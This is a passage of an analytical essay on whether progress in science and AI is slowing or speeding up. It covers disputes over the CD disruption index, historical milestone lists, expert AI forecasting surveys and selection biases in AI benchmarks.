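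They also re-examined a simulation in which Park and colleagues shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number each work made and received. The average score fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it did in the real one. A paper with no recorded references before the shuffle has none afterwards, so it keeps its score of 1.

*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) gives another example of how much these few records matter. It compares review papers, which summarise existing research, with the papers they cite. With every record included, the reviews averaged −0.001 and the cited papers 0.018, so the reviews looked less disruptive, as one would expect. Without the papers that had no references, less than 2.5% of the total, the order reversed, with reviews averaging −0.006 and the cited papers −0.007.

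### Patents cut off at 1976

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, accept the CD index as a measure but dispute how Park and colleagues applied it to patents. Park and colleagues left out citations to patents granted before 1976, the year the US Patent Office began keeping machine-readable records. A patent from 1980 mostly cites patents granted before 1976, whereas one from 2003 rarely does. US patent 4,181,011, issued in 1980, cites 13 patents from 1958 to 1974, none of which appear in Park and colleagues' data. US patent 6,511,791, issued in 2003, cites 11 patents granted since 1976, all of which appear.

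Macher and colleagues call the resulting error truncation bias. When they restored the older citations, the average score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the average for 2010 stayed at 0.05. The fall over the period was therefore 0.04 instead of 0.34, or 88% smaller.

The 88% applies only to the fall in the average score of patents between 1980 and 2010, not to papers, and it measures only the effect of omitting pre-1976 citations. How large the remaining fall looks depends on the scale. Macher and colleagues call it marginal because 0.04 is only 2% of the range from −1 to 1. But Park and colleagues gave their headline results as percentage changes, and in those terms a fall from 0.09 to 0.05 is a drop of about 44%.

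The strongest evidence for truncation comes from changing the cut-off date. Macher and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the records began in 1986, and again as if they began in 1996. Each time, the average was high just after the false start date and then fell steeply, although the complete data showed little change in those years. The timing of a real decline in invention would not depend on the cut-off. Lorenz-Meyer (2024) reports in *Research has lost none of its innovative drive* that the error from the 1976 cut-off shrank during the 1990s and was close to zero from 2005.

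Truncation also helps explain why Holst and colleagues still found a fall of 0.16 for patents. Their extra term accounts for patents with no recorded references, but a patent that has lost only its older references, like P in the second row of the first table, still gets an inflated score.

A second fault, exclusion bias, distorts the recent years of the series. Under a 1999 law, the Patent Office began publishing applications before deciding whether to grant them, and later patents could cite those applications. By 2015, a quarter of all citations in US patents were to applications. Park and colleagues counted only citations to granted patents, so recent reference lists also appeared shorter than they were. If the pre-1976 citations are restored but applications are still ignored, the average score falls and then rises, and is almost the same in 2016 as in 1980. With both corrections, it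 declines slightly until 2005 and then stays roughly level.

The corrections also change the number of highly disruptive patents. Under the original method, the number scoring above 0.75 fell by 53% between 1980 and 2010. After both corrections, it more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. But the Patent Office granted more than twice as many patents a year in 2011–2016 as it had on average in 1980–2010, so the higher count doesn't show that a patent had become more likely to be disruptive.

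### The reply

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) respond to Holst and colleagues with their own regression. It includes the extra term for missing references, and the disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 for papers in Web of Science and by 0.155 for patents. They point out that Holst and colleagues' tables also contain statistically significant declines. For patents, the two teams ran essentially the same model on the same 2.9 million records and got the same result. They disagree about whether the remaining decline matters.

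Statistical significance can't settle that, because with millions of records even a tiny fall is significant. Park and colleagues therefore compare the fall for papers, 0.082, with the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. By that comparison, the fall is large relative to the usual differences between papers. It is still far smaller than the original falls of 0.36 to 0.48 in the table above, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the regression also adjusts for other changes.

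Park and colleagues also recalculated the trend with four alternative measures, leaving out every paper with no recorded references. To compare the results, they converted each score to a percentile, the share of papers that score lower.

| Alternative measure | Fall in Web of Science, 1945–2010 (percentile points) | Fall in SciSciNet, 1945–2010 (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the works that later authors cite, relative to the paper | 36 | 22 |
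| CD index that requires later papers to cite several of the references | 23 | 17 |
| CD index without papers that cite only the references | 16 | 10 |
| Whether the CD index is above zero | 7.5 | 4 |

All eight estimates show a decline, which is good evidence that papers with empty reference lists don't explain all of it. The size of the decline is much less certain, since the largest estimate is nine times the smallest. Papers with incomplete reference lists also remain in the data, and *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that the index tends to inflate the scores of papers with very few recorded references. If incomplete lists have become rarer, better records could explain part of the remaining decline.

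On the simulation, Park and colleagues say that shuffling leaves *n*_K almost unchanged, so the average in the shuffled networks would fall even without missing references. They therefore use a version of the index that omits *n*_K. This version declines in the real network and stays flat in the shuffled ones. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shuffled paper almost never shares a citation with one of its own references. With *n*_J near zero, the score is close to *n*_I/*n*_I, or 1, whatever the share of records with missing references. A better check is their regression that includes each work's score in the shuffled networks as well as the term for missing references. That regression still gives falls of 0.044 for papers and 0.068 for patents.

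Park and colleagues also find fault with their critics' data. When they matched the SciSciNet sample to Web of Science, about 20% of the matched works were not research articles. These included 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and the like, and a title search found 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books. Many such works have no references, so the lack of a reference list is not an error in the data. Holst and colleagues had opened the originals of 100 papers. Web of Science contained 48 of these and had properly recorded the references for 45. SciSciNet is therefore a poor guide to how many references were missing from the original study. But the 972,161 papers with the maximum score came from Web of Science itself.

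Some of those papers may deserve their score. Park and colleagues say they deliberately included works without references because a founding paper may have nothing to cite, and they give Dennis Gabor's paper on holography as an example. In the critics' sample of 100 patents, they found only one missing citation that met the study's rules. The others were to documents such as foreign patents, applications and scientific articles, which the study deliberately excluded. This answers the charge of careless data entry, but a deliberate rule can still cause truncation or exclusion bias if it removes more references in some years than in others.

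### The dispute in 2026

*Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues and a reply from Park and colleagues on 12 August 2026. The critique's title now says that data faults "can partially drive" the measured decline, a weaker claim than the "hidden drivers" of the 2024 version. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, still told Vrije Universiteit Brussel that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but he added that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, describes the remaining decline as large. The two teams also disagree about whether the critics properly reconstructed the Web of Science analysis. The Economist considered the wider question of a slowdown unresolved.

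A separate objection would apply even if no references were missing. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls as the number of citations grows. Suppose six papers cite a paper P but not its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references. P's score is then 0.4. If ten more papers cite only the references, the score halves to 0.2, although the citations to P are unchanged. The Economist reports that Petersen and colleagues' reanalysis found a possible rise in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015. That period excludes the years of steepest decline, so the finding can't settle what happened before 1990.

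Park, Leahey and Funk now rely partly on the number of studies that agree with them. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with two other researchers, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies use the same few databases, so the total overstates the amount of independent evidence. The list includes Holst and colleagues, whose regression the paper describes as showing a significant decline, and Macher and colleagues, whose results it describes as showing a more modest one.

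The studies that don't use citations are more useful here because missing references cannot affect them. One analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Another found that leading firms had become less likely to lose their position to a rival, but this is a result about competition, which can weaken even when technology is advancing quickly.

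Wu and colleagues also argue that a data fault would affect all fields alike, whereas disruptiveness has risen in some, including fetal surgery and, since 2014, AI research. But Macher and colleagues found that truncation bias was largest in mechanical patents and smallest in information technology, where inventors cite newer work. Differences between fields therefore don't rule out a data fault.

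## Timelines of milestones, written afterwards or fixed in advance

Huebner's list of inventions pointed to a decline, but several lists of historical turning points show progress speeding up. These lists are much shorter, with a dozen or so entries covering thousands of years, and analysts study the gaps between entries instead of counting entries per person. Timelines of AI progress work similarly over a few decades. Most have the weakness that their compilers already know what happened. Surveys and forecasting panels avoid this by fixing the questions beforehand, though someone still has to choose them.

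### Schmidhuber's shrinking intervals

In 2006, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, fitted 40,000 years of history to a simple pattern in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He counted back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and found that the main developments in history books came roughly 512 lifetimes before that date, then 256, then 128 and so on, halving each time. The table gives some of his entries.

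| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BCE | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing |
| 16 | 760 CE | Book printing in China |
| 4 | 1720 | Steam engines and the start of the Industrial Revolution |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines and cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
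| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web |

If the intervals keep halving, they shrink to zero in 2040, a date Schmidhuber called the Omega point. He found a similar pattern in a shorter list of computing breakthroughs, from the first mechanical calculator in 1623 to the Web in 1990. The next one was due by 2015.

Schmidhuber allowed an error of roughly 10% on each date, so most of the list would fit another end date just as well. Replacing 2040 with 2006, the year he wrote, shifts every entry by 34 years. That is about 5% of eight lifetimes (640 years), so all seven entries from that long ago or earlier would still fit. Only the handful of entries since about 1700 are useful for distinguishing an end in 2040 from one in 2006, and some of those, such as the Enlightenment, lasted for decades.

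Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963, didn't expect to live long past 2040 and admitted that he very much wanted to witness the Omega point, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him and ignored the rest. He also imagined a historian in 1525. Printing had reached Europe in about 1444, Columbus had arrived in America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun 24 years after that. Because the interval had halved, the historian could have concluded that history would converge in about 1540. Kurzweil had supported his claim of acceleration with lists by several historians, but Schmidhuber pointed out that these historians were all contemporaries and could share the same bias.

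### How memory can produce acceleration

Schmidhuber suggested that people and history books may give equal space to longer and longer periods the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as events from one to two lifetimes ago, although the earlier period is twice as long.

This rule can turn a steady history into an accelerating one. Suppose that one important event happens every year, and that a chronicler remembers only one event for each doubling of age. If the chronicler writes in year *T* and the youngest remembered event is *c* years old, the remembered events happened in the years

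$$t_k=T-c\,2^k,\qquad k=0,1,2,\dots$$

The gap between event *k* + 1 and event *k* is *c*2^*k* years, so each gap is half as long as the one before it. A reader who expects the halving to continue will add further gaps of *c*/2, *c*/4 and so on after the youngest event. These add up to *c*, which gives an end date of

$$(T-c)+c\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=T$$

The end date is always the year of writing. The table shows two chroniclers whose youngest remembered event is ten years old.

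| Year of writing | Remembered events | Gaps in years | Projected end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1740, 1820, 1860, 1880, 1890 | 80, 40, 20, 10 | 1900 |
| 2000 | 1840, 1920, 1960, 1980, 1990 | 80, 40, 20, 10 | 2000 |

Each chronicler sees the same acceleration and concludes that history is about to culminate, although the true rate of events never changed. This example shows an extreme form of recency bias and leaves out recognition lag, which made the list in the earlier worked example peak several decades before its author's time.

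The imaginary historian's end date was 15 years in the future and Schmidhuber's was 34, whereas the strict rule puts the end in the present. Small changes in dating could account for the difference. Schmidhuber dated two entries to about 1960 and 2000, and adding the 40-year gap to the later date gives 2040. If he had dated the later entry to 1990, when the Web began, the gap would have been 30 years and the end date 2020.

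History may still have accelerated, since people whose memory follows the rule would write a similar list either way. Lists written in earlier centuries would be a better test, because under the memory rule each should converge on its own author's lifetime. Schmidhuber's only example was an invented historian, so he raised the possibility without testing it.

### Modis and the fourteen milestones

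Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, also found that history had been accelerating, but concluded that the acceleration was ending. He collected 128 milestones. Some came from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied 25, Modis and Eric Schwartz of Boston University another 25, and ChatGPT produced 25 more, which Modis checked and edited. Four other scientists looked at the list and each suggested one or two additions.

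Many of the entries referred to the same developments, so Modis grouped them into clusters and gave each cluster an average date. He ended up with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023.

He then defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. His reasoning was that a milestone matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer. He assumed that all 14 milestones were equally important, which gives

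$$\Delta C_i=\frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

Here Δ*C* is the complexity that milestone *i* adds, *I* is the importance that all the milestones share, and Δ*T* is the number of years until the next milestone. The next table applies the formula to his most recent dates, with *I* set to 1.

| Milestone | Date | Years to next milestone | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance and printing | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
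| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

Modis fitted a bell curve to the 13 known values and found that it peaked between the Internet and AI milestones. On this curve, the next comparable milestone is due in 2050–2052 and the one after it in 2085–2092, and the gaps keep getting longer.

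His figures for "complexity" contain no information beyond the dates of the milestones, although the word suggests that he measured something about society. They also depend heavily on the assumption that all the milestones are equally important. If the Internet and the human genome mattered only half as much as nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, they added 0.018 instead of 0.036, and complexity would have fallen since 1951 instead of rising.

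Including AI also changes how important earlier milestones appear. Modis had expected a milestone in about 2033 and named AI as a candidate. The gap after the Internet would then have been 38 years, and the Internet's contribution 0.026. By dating AI to 2023, he shortened the gap to 28 years and raised the Internet's contribution by 36%, although he had learned nothing new about the Internet. Adding smartphones, dated to 2009, would double that contribution.

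The way Modis sorted the dates may also have favoured acceleration. His bins grow geometrically longer further back in time, so a short recent period and a very long early one each get one bin, much as in Schmidhuber's rule. If every bin holds an event and yields one date, the dates will bunch towards the present whatever the true rate. As of 2025, his milestones from fire to the Internet are on average 2.3 times as old as their successors, and 11 of the 12 ratios lie between 1.7 and 2.7, so the list is very similar to one made by picking one event for each doubling of age.

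In 2012 Modis wrote that fading memory could by itself explain the exponential pattern. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would know of either in a thousand years. In his 2025 paper he replies that people are unlikely to forget the most important milestones, especially those from the few centuries since the Renaissance, which have the most influence on the fitted curve. He adds that people are unlikely to have missed a recent milestone, since they recognised the Internet and AI at once and expected nuclear energy before it arrived.

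The point about the Renaissance is reasonable, because historians have plenty of records from that period. The argument about recent milestones is weaker, because anyone asked for examples of recent breakthroughs will name those that people have already recognised. The examples therefore cannot show that there are no others.

His robustness checks have a similar limit. Using only the 56 milestones that appear at least twice in the data gives nearly the same forecasts as using all 128, and the curve resembles the one he published in 2002. But the 56 are a subset of the 128, and the 2002 study also used three of the main sources. ChatGPT is hardly an independent source either, since it was trained on what recent authors have written about history. As with the lists of inventions, agreement among the sources cannot reveal a bias they all share.

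### Charts of AI against people

AI timelines cover too short a period for much forgetting, but they have a different problem. A popular kind of chart shows machines' scores on several benchmarks, rescaled so that human performance is at the same height on each. Scores on older tests, such as recognising handwriting and speech, take many years to reach the human level, while scores on newer language tests pass it within a year or two. Other timelines list "firsts", such as a computer beating the world chess champion in 1997 or AlphaGo beating a leading Go player in 2016.

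A task usually enters such a chart or list after a machine has succeeded at it. This makes the newest tasks look easier, because a recent task can appear only if a machine mastered it quickly. In a hypothetical case, researchers introduce many tests each year, and machines are equally likely to take any time from 1 to 20 years to reach human level on them. At the end of 2025, someone charts the tests on which machines have succeeded.

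| Year the tests appeared | Share on the chart | Average years to human level, charted tests | Share solved within 5 years, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100% | 10.5 | 25% |
| 2010 | 75% | 8 | 25% |
| 2015 | 50% | 5.5 | 25% |
| 2020 | 25% | 3 | 25% |

Machines got no faster at mastering tests, as the last column shows by including the tests they have not yet solved. The chart leaves those tests out, so the time to human level appears to fall from more than ten years to three. A chart-maker could fix this by recording every test from the year it appears, then comparing the share of each year's tests that machines solved within the same number of years.

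Abandoned goals are harder to identify afterwards than achieved ones, because laboratories rarely announce that they have stopped trying to win at a particular video game. A task that no company finds worth attempting may never appear on a timeline. If researchers increasingly choose goals that suit their current methods, a list of firsts will grow faster even if the methods improve at a constant rate.

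"Human level" can also mean the level of novices or of experts. If a model scores 70, 80 and 90 in successive years, it overtakes novices, who score 75, in the second year and experts, who score 88, in the third. A chart that uses experts for older tests and novices for recent ones would show a speed-up for that reason alone.

### Milestones fixed in a survey

A list of milestones fixed in advance still includes those that AI fails to reach. The longest-running example for AI is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, in which researchers who have published at leading AI venues predict when machines will be able to do particular tasks. The latest results are from the 2024 round, which had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to AI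 Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical, apart from additions and small edits to keep the task descriptions accurate.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 round had 39 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and installing the wiring in a house. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to, so abandoned goals can still count as feasible. Each researcher saw four tasks and gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each. Grace and colleagues turned each set of pairs into a probability curve and averaged the curves.

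The table shows the year by which the averaged curve reaches 50% for two more general questions.

| Question | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the 2023 answers are almost 70 years apart. Wording also mattered in other ways. The 50% point for machines doing every task was 34 years away when researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, but 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the results depend on judgements about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Keeping the wording and analysis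 the same avoids much of this problem when comparing survey rounds, but it doesn't make the forecast dates more reliable.

Even comparisons between rounds can mislead. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones. Some of the 15 postponements may reflect the surveys' design rather than disappointment with progress. AI Impacts kept every 2016 task on the list, even if machines had arguably already done it, and the fitted curves can only begin at the time of the survey. Suppose researchers in 2016 expected a task to take three years, and machines did it in two. The 2022 survey would still date the task to 2022 or later, so an early success would look like a delay of at least three years.

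This effect had little time to build up between 2022 and 2023, and forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier while 11 moved later. The average shift was one year. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which covers a separate 2019 survey, also found that researchers expected many milestones sooner than their colleagues had in 2016.

AI Impacts also asked respondents about past progress. In 2023, 60% thought their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% thought the first half was faster. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign of acceleration. It could be, but most respondents also chose the second half in 2016 and 2022, and recency bias would produce the same answer even if progress had been steady for decades.

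*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the people it contacted in 2023, so its results could have this bias. But the one large difference in response rates it found that was relevant to timing would have skewed the forecasts later, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected advanced AI sooner and were less likely to respond.

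### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A forecast becomes evidence about AI progress once its date arrives or the event happens. Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had himself taken part in a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel began in June 2025 and includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

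Todd compared forecasts with outcomes on several measures, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, and the 80% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
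| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, at a yearly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

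He attributes some of his errors to how he read percentages. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark could represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these gains are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. A forecaster who projects a low score forward by adding the same number of percentage points each period will therefore expect too little progress, even if the log-odds rise steadily.

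Forecasters still made errors when they had recent information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

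The largest error was in mathematics. Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

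If the solution is correct, it is strong evidence about mathematics, because AI Impacts chose the task in advance, when success seemed decades away. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because Todd picked it out afterwards from a survey of dozens of tasks. Hindsight can bias that choice even though the list itself was fixed in advance. Scoring every task on the list, including the laundry and the house wiring, would show how typical the mathematics result was.

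### How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

Others who scored forecasts over roughly the same period reached different conclusions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, their own April 2025 scenario of unusually rapid AI progress. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest public predictions". By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true.

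| Scored by | Forecasts chosen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Mainly those of a forecasting panel | Progress faster than most people expected |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | A scenario of very fast progress | Progress at 65–75% of the predicted pace |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Eleven prominent predictions | One of five settled forecasts came true |

Both verdicts can be true, because cautious forecasters expected less than happened and bold ones expected more. The website's list includes predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would soon be obsolete. People noticed such claims because they were extreme, so a low success rate among them is weak evidence about the pace of AI.

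One set of forecasts can give different estimates of the pace of progress, depending on how the results are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories and averaged the categories, progress came out at 58–66% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because categories with many predictions then carried more weight. They consider the grouped figures more informative. The individual results also varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, although they had predicted 13. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the $18 billion in the scenario.

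The gap is wider still when the forecasts concern benefits to society. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026), an unofficial website, follows 18 aims taken from a 2024 essay by Amodei, including preventing nearly all infectious disease and doubling the human lifespan. In November 2026 the average score was 17.9 out of 100, by the website's own judgement. Amodei expected the medical advances to take 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived, so a low score at this stage is compatible with very fast progress in AI capabilities.

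All these scores measure surprise, which differs from pace. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 20 points every year, and forecasters always expect 10. They will underestimate progress every year, although it never accelerates. If they raise their forecasts to 25, the same steady progress will look disappointing. Todd's results show that AI advanced faster than most people expected. To find out whether it also sped up, one needs the actual scores, including those from earlier years.

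### The selection that remains

Question-writers have to choose milestones that someone can later verify. A benchmark score or a company's revenue is easy to check, but it is much harder to settle whether AI has acquired good judgement or can be trusted with an unfamiliar job, so such abilities seldom become forecasting questions. If models improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on others, a forecasting panel will record the faster part of the progress.

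Forecasting questions must also interest people enough to answer them, and the interesting ones tend to concern abilities that companies are already trying to improve, such as mathematics and programming. Few forecasters would spend time on whether AI can reconcile a charity's accounts, even if more people would benefit from the answer.

Finally, a good question must be uncertain when it is written. There is no point in asking about a task that models already do well, and little in asking about one that everybody expects to take a century. Uncertain questions are useful for comparing forecasters, but regularly replacing them with new uncertain ones can completely hide a change of pace. Suppose a panel writes ten new questions each year about milestones that it accurately judges to have a 50% chance of happening within twelve months. About five will happen whether the year is slow or fast,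 because the panel will have chosen more ambitious milestones for a fast year.

Keeping the same questions for many years, as AI Impacts does, makes results comparable across years, but the list of tasks gradually becomes less useful. Once machines can do the easier tasks, only the hardest ones can show further progress, and long gaps between successes may reflect large differences in difficulty between the remaining tasks rather than slower progress in AI.

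## Which tasks become AI benchmarks

A fixed list of tasks gradually runs out of useful questions, so benchmark designers write new ones. A new task affects the measured pace of AI only if someone can mark the answers, current models find it hard, developers report their results on it and the benchmark stays in use. These conditions can distort a trend, much as a chronicler's choice of which inventions to list can. But benchmarks have one advantage over lists of inventions, because researchers can give the same test to old and new models.

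### Tasks that are cheap to mark

Researchers rerun a benchmark for every new model, so they need a cheap way to mark the outputs. Usually a program compares each output with a stored answer or runs a set of checks on it. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says human marking used to be far too expensive for tests with about a thousand questions.

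Adamczewski's own benchmark, MirrorCode, suits automatic marking unusually well because an existing program defines what counts as correct. A model gets the program's documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read, and must write a new program that behaves identically. Programmers seldom get such exact instructions at work. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, describes a similar constraint on a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, which had to be interesting and also have solutions that "happen to be verifiable".

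*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks. It reports that most benchmarks deal with text rather than sound, images or video, and that safety tests are almost entirely in English. One of the studies compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI, and found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks. Because the review looked specifically for papers about the failings of benchmarks, it identifies faults but does not measure how common they are.

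Huebner's list had the same selection bias, because it included only separate inventions that a chronicler would notice. The bias may distort measurements of AI's pace more, because developers can use an automatic check to train a model as well as test it. Benchmarks, like forecasting questions, may therefore capture the faster part of AI progress.

### Tasks just beyond current models

A benchmark is most useful when the best current models fail most of it but later models may do better. Burnham says that writing a benchmark on which models started at zero was once almost too easy, but now takes more ingenuity. He suggests releasing a few sample tasks early to see whether models can already do them. Models could do some of MirrorCode's early tasks before the benchmark came out.

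Benchmark designers choose tasks that a model has failed, unlike historians, who choose achievements after someone has succeeded. Selecting for failure can make models appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks on any attempt. A designer tests it once on each task and keeps the 500 or so that it fails. The model's recorded score on those tasks is zero, but it would solve about half of them on a second attempt. A later model that is no better would therefore seem to have gained about 50 percentage points. This effect is called regression to the mean, and the designer can avoid mistaking it for progress by ignoring the trial results and retesting the original model on the selected tasks.

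Renewing the tests regularly can also hide the pace of progress, just as renewing forecasting questions can. Suppose the ability of the best model, *θ*, rises by one unit a year. Every two years, designers introduce a test whose difficulty, *d*, is one unit above the best model's ability. Scores follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

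| Point in the cycle | *θ* − *d* | Score | Time at the original pace | Time if progress and renewal both double in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test appears | −1 | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0 | 50% | 1 year | 6 months |
| Just before the next test | 1 | 73% | 2 years | 1 year |

When the next test appears, the score drops back to 27% and starts climbing again. After four years at double speed, the best model has gained eight units of ability instead of four, but its score on each test has still risen from 27% to 73%. The scores alone therefore can't show how fast ability is growing.

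The dates show that benchmark cycles have become shorter, but this doesn't prove that progress is faster. If ability still rose by one unit a year, and designers introduced a new test each year set half a unit above the best model's ability, scores on each test would rise from 38% to 62% and each test would last half as long as before. Shorter cycles alone are therefore weak evidence of faster progress, including in the dispute over whether AI progress sped up in 2024.

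Even dated scores can fail to show a speed-up if the new tests cover a wider range of difficulty. Suppose ability starts rising by two units a year, and designers respond with tests set two units above the best model's ability that cover twice the range of difficulty. The curve of score against ability is then half as steep, so the score depends on (*θ* − *d*)/2. Over two years this value still rises from −1 to 1, and the score from 27% to 73%.

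### Results that developers report

A company announcing a model has many tests to choose from. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Quality only partly explains which few benchmarks become standard. According to Eriksson and colleagues, a benchmark can also spread simply because it first appeared alongside a model that became popular.

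OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with three benchmarks on which the model scored between 98% and 100%. The tables further down include tests on which it trails a rival. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who read only the opening would get a different impression of the model from someone who read the tables.

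The apparent size of the improvement also depends on the choice of tests. The next table compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model on five of the benchmarks in the announcement.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 1.84 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 1.16 |
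| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 2.12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 0.07 |

Progress looks like a leap on Terminal-Bench Science but almost flat on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Converting the scores to log-odds makes FrontierMath's gain the largest but doesn't make the five gains any more similar. If companies emphasised the tests with the largest gains at every release, each new model would look like a leap even if the typical gain were shrinking, an effect similar to recency bias.

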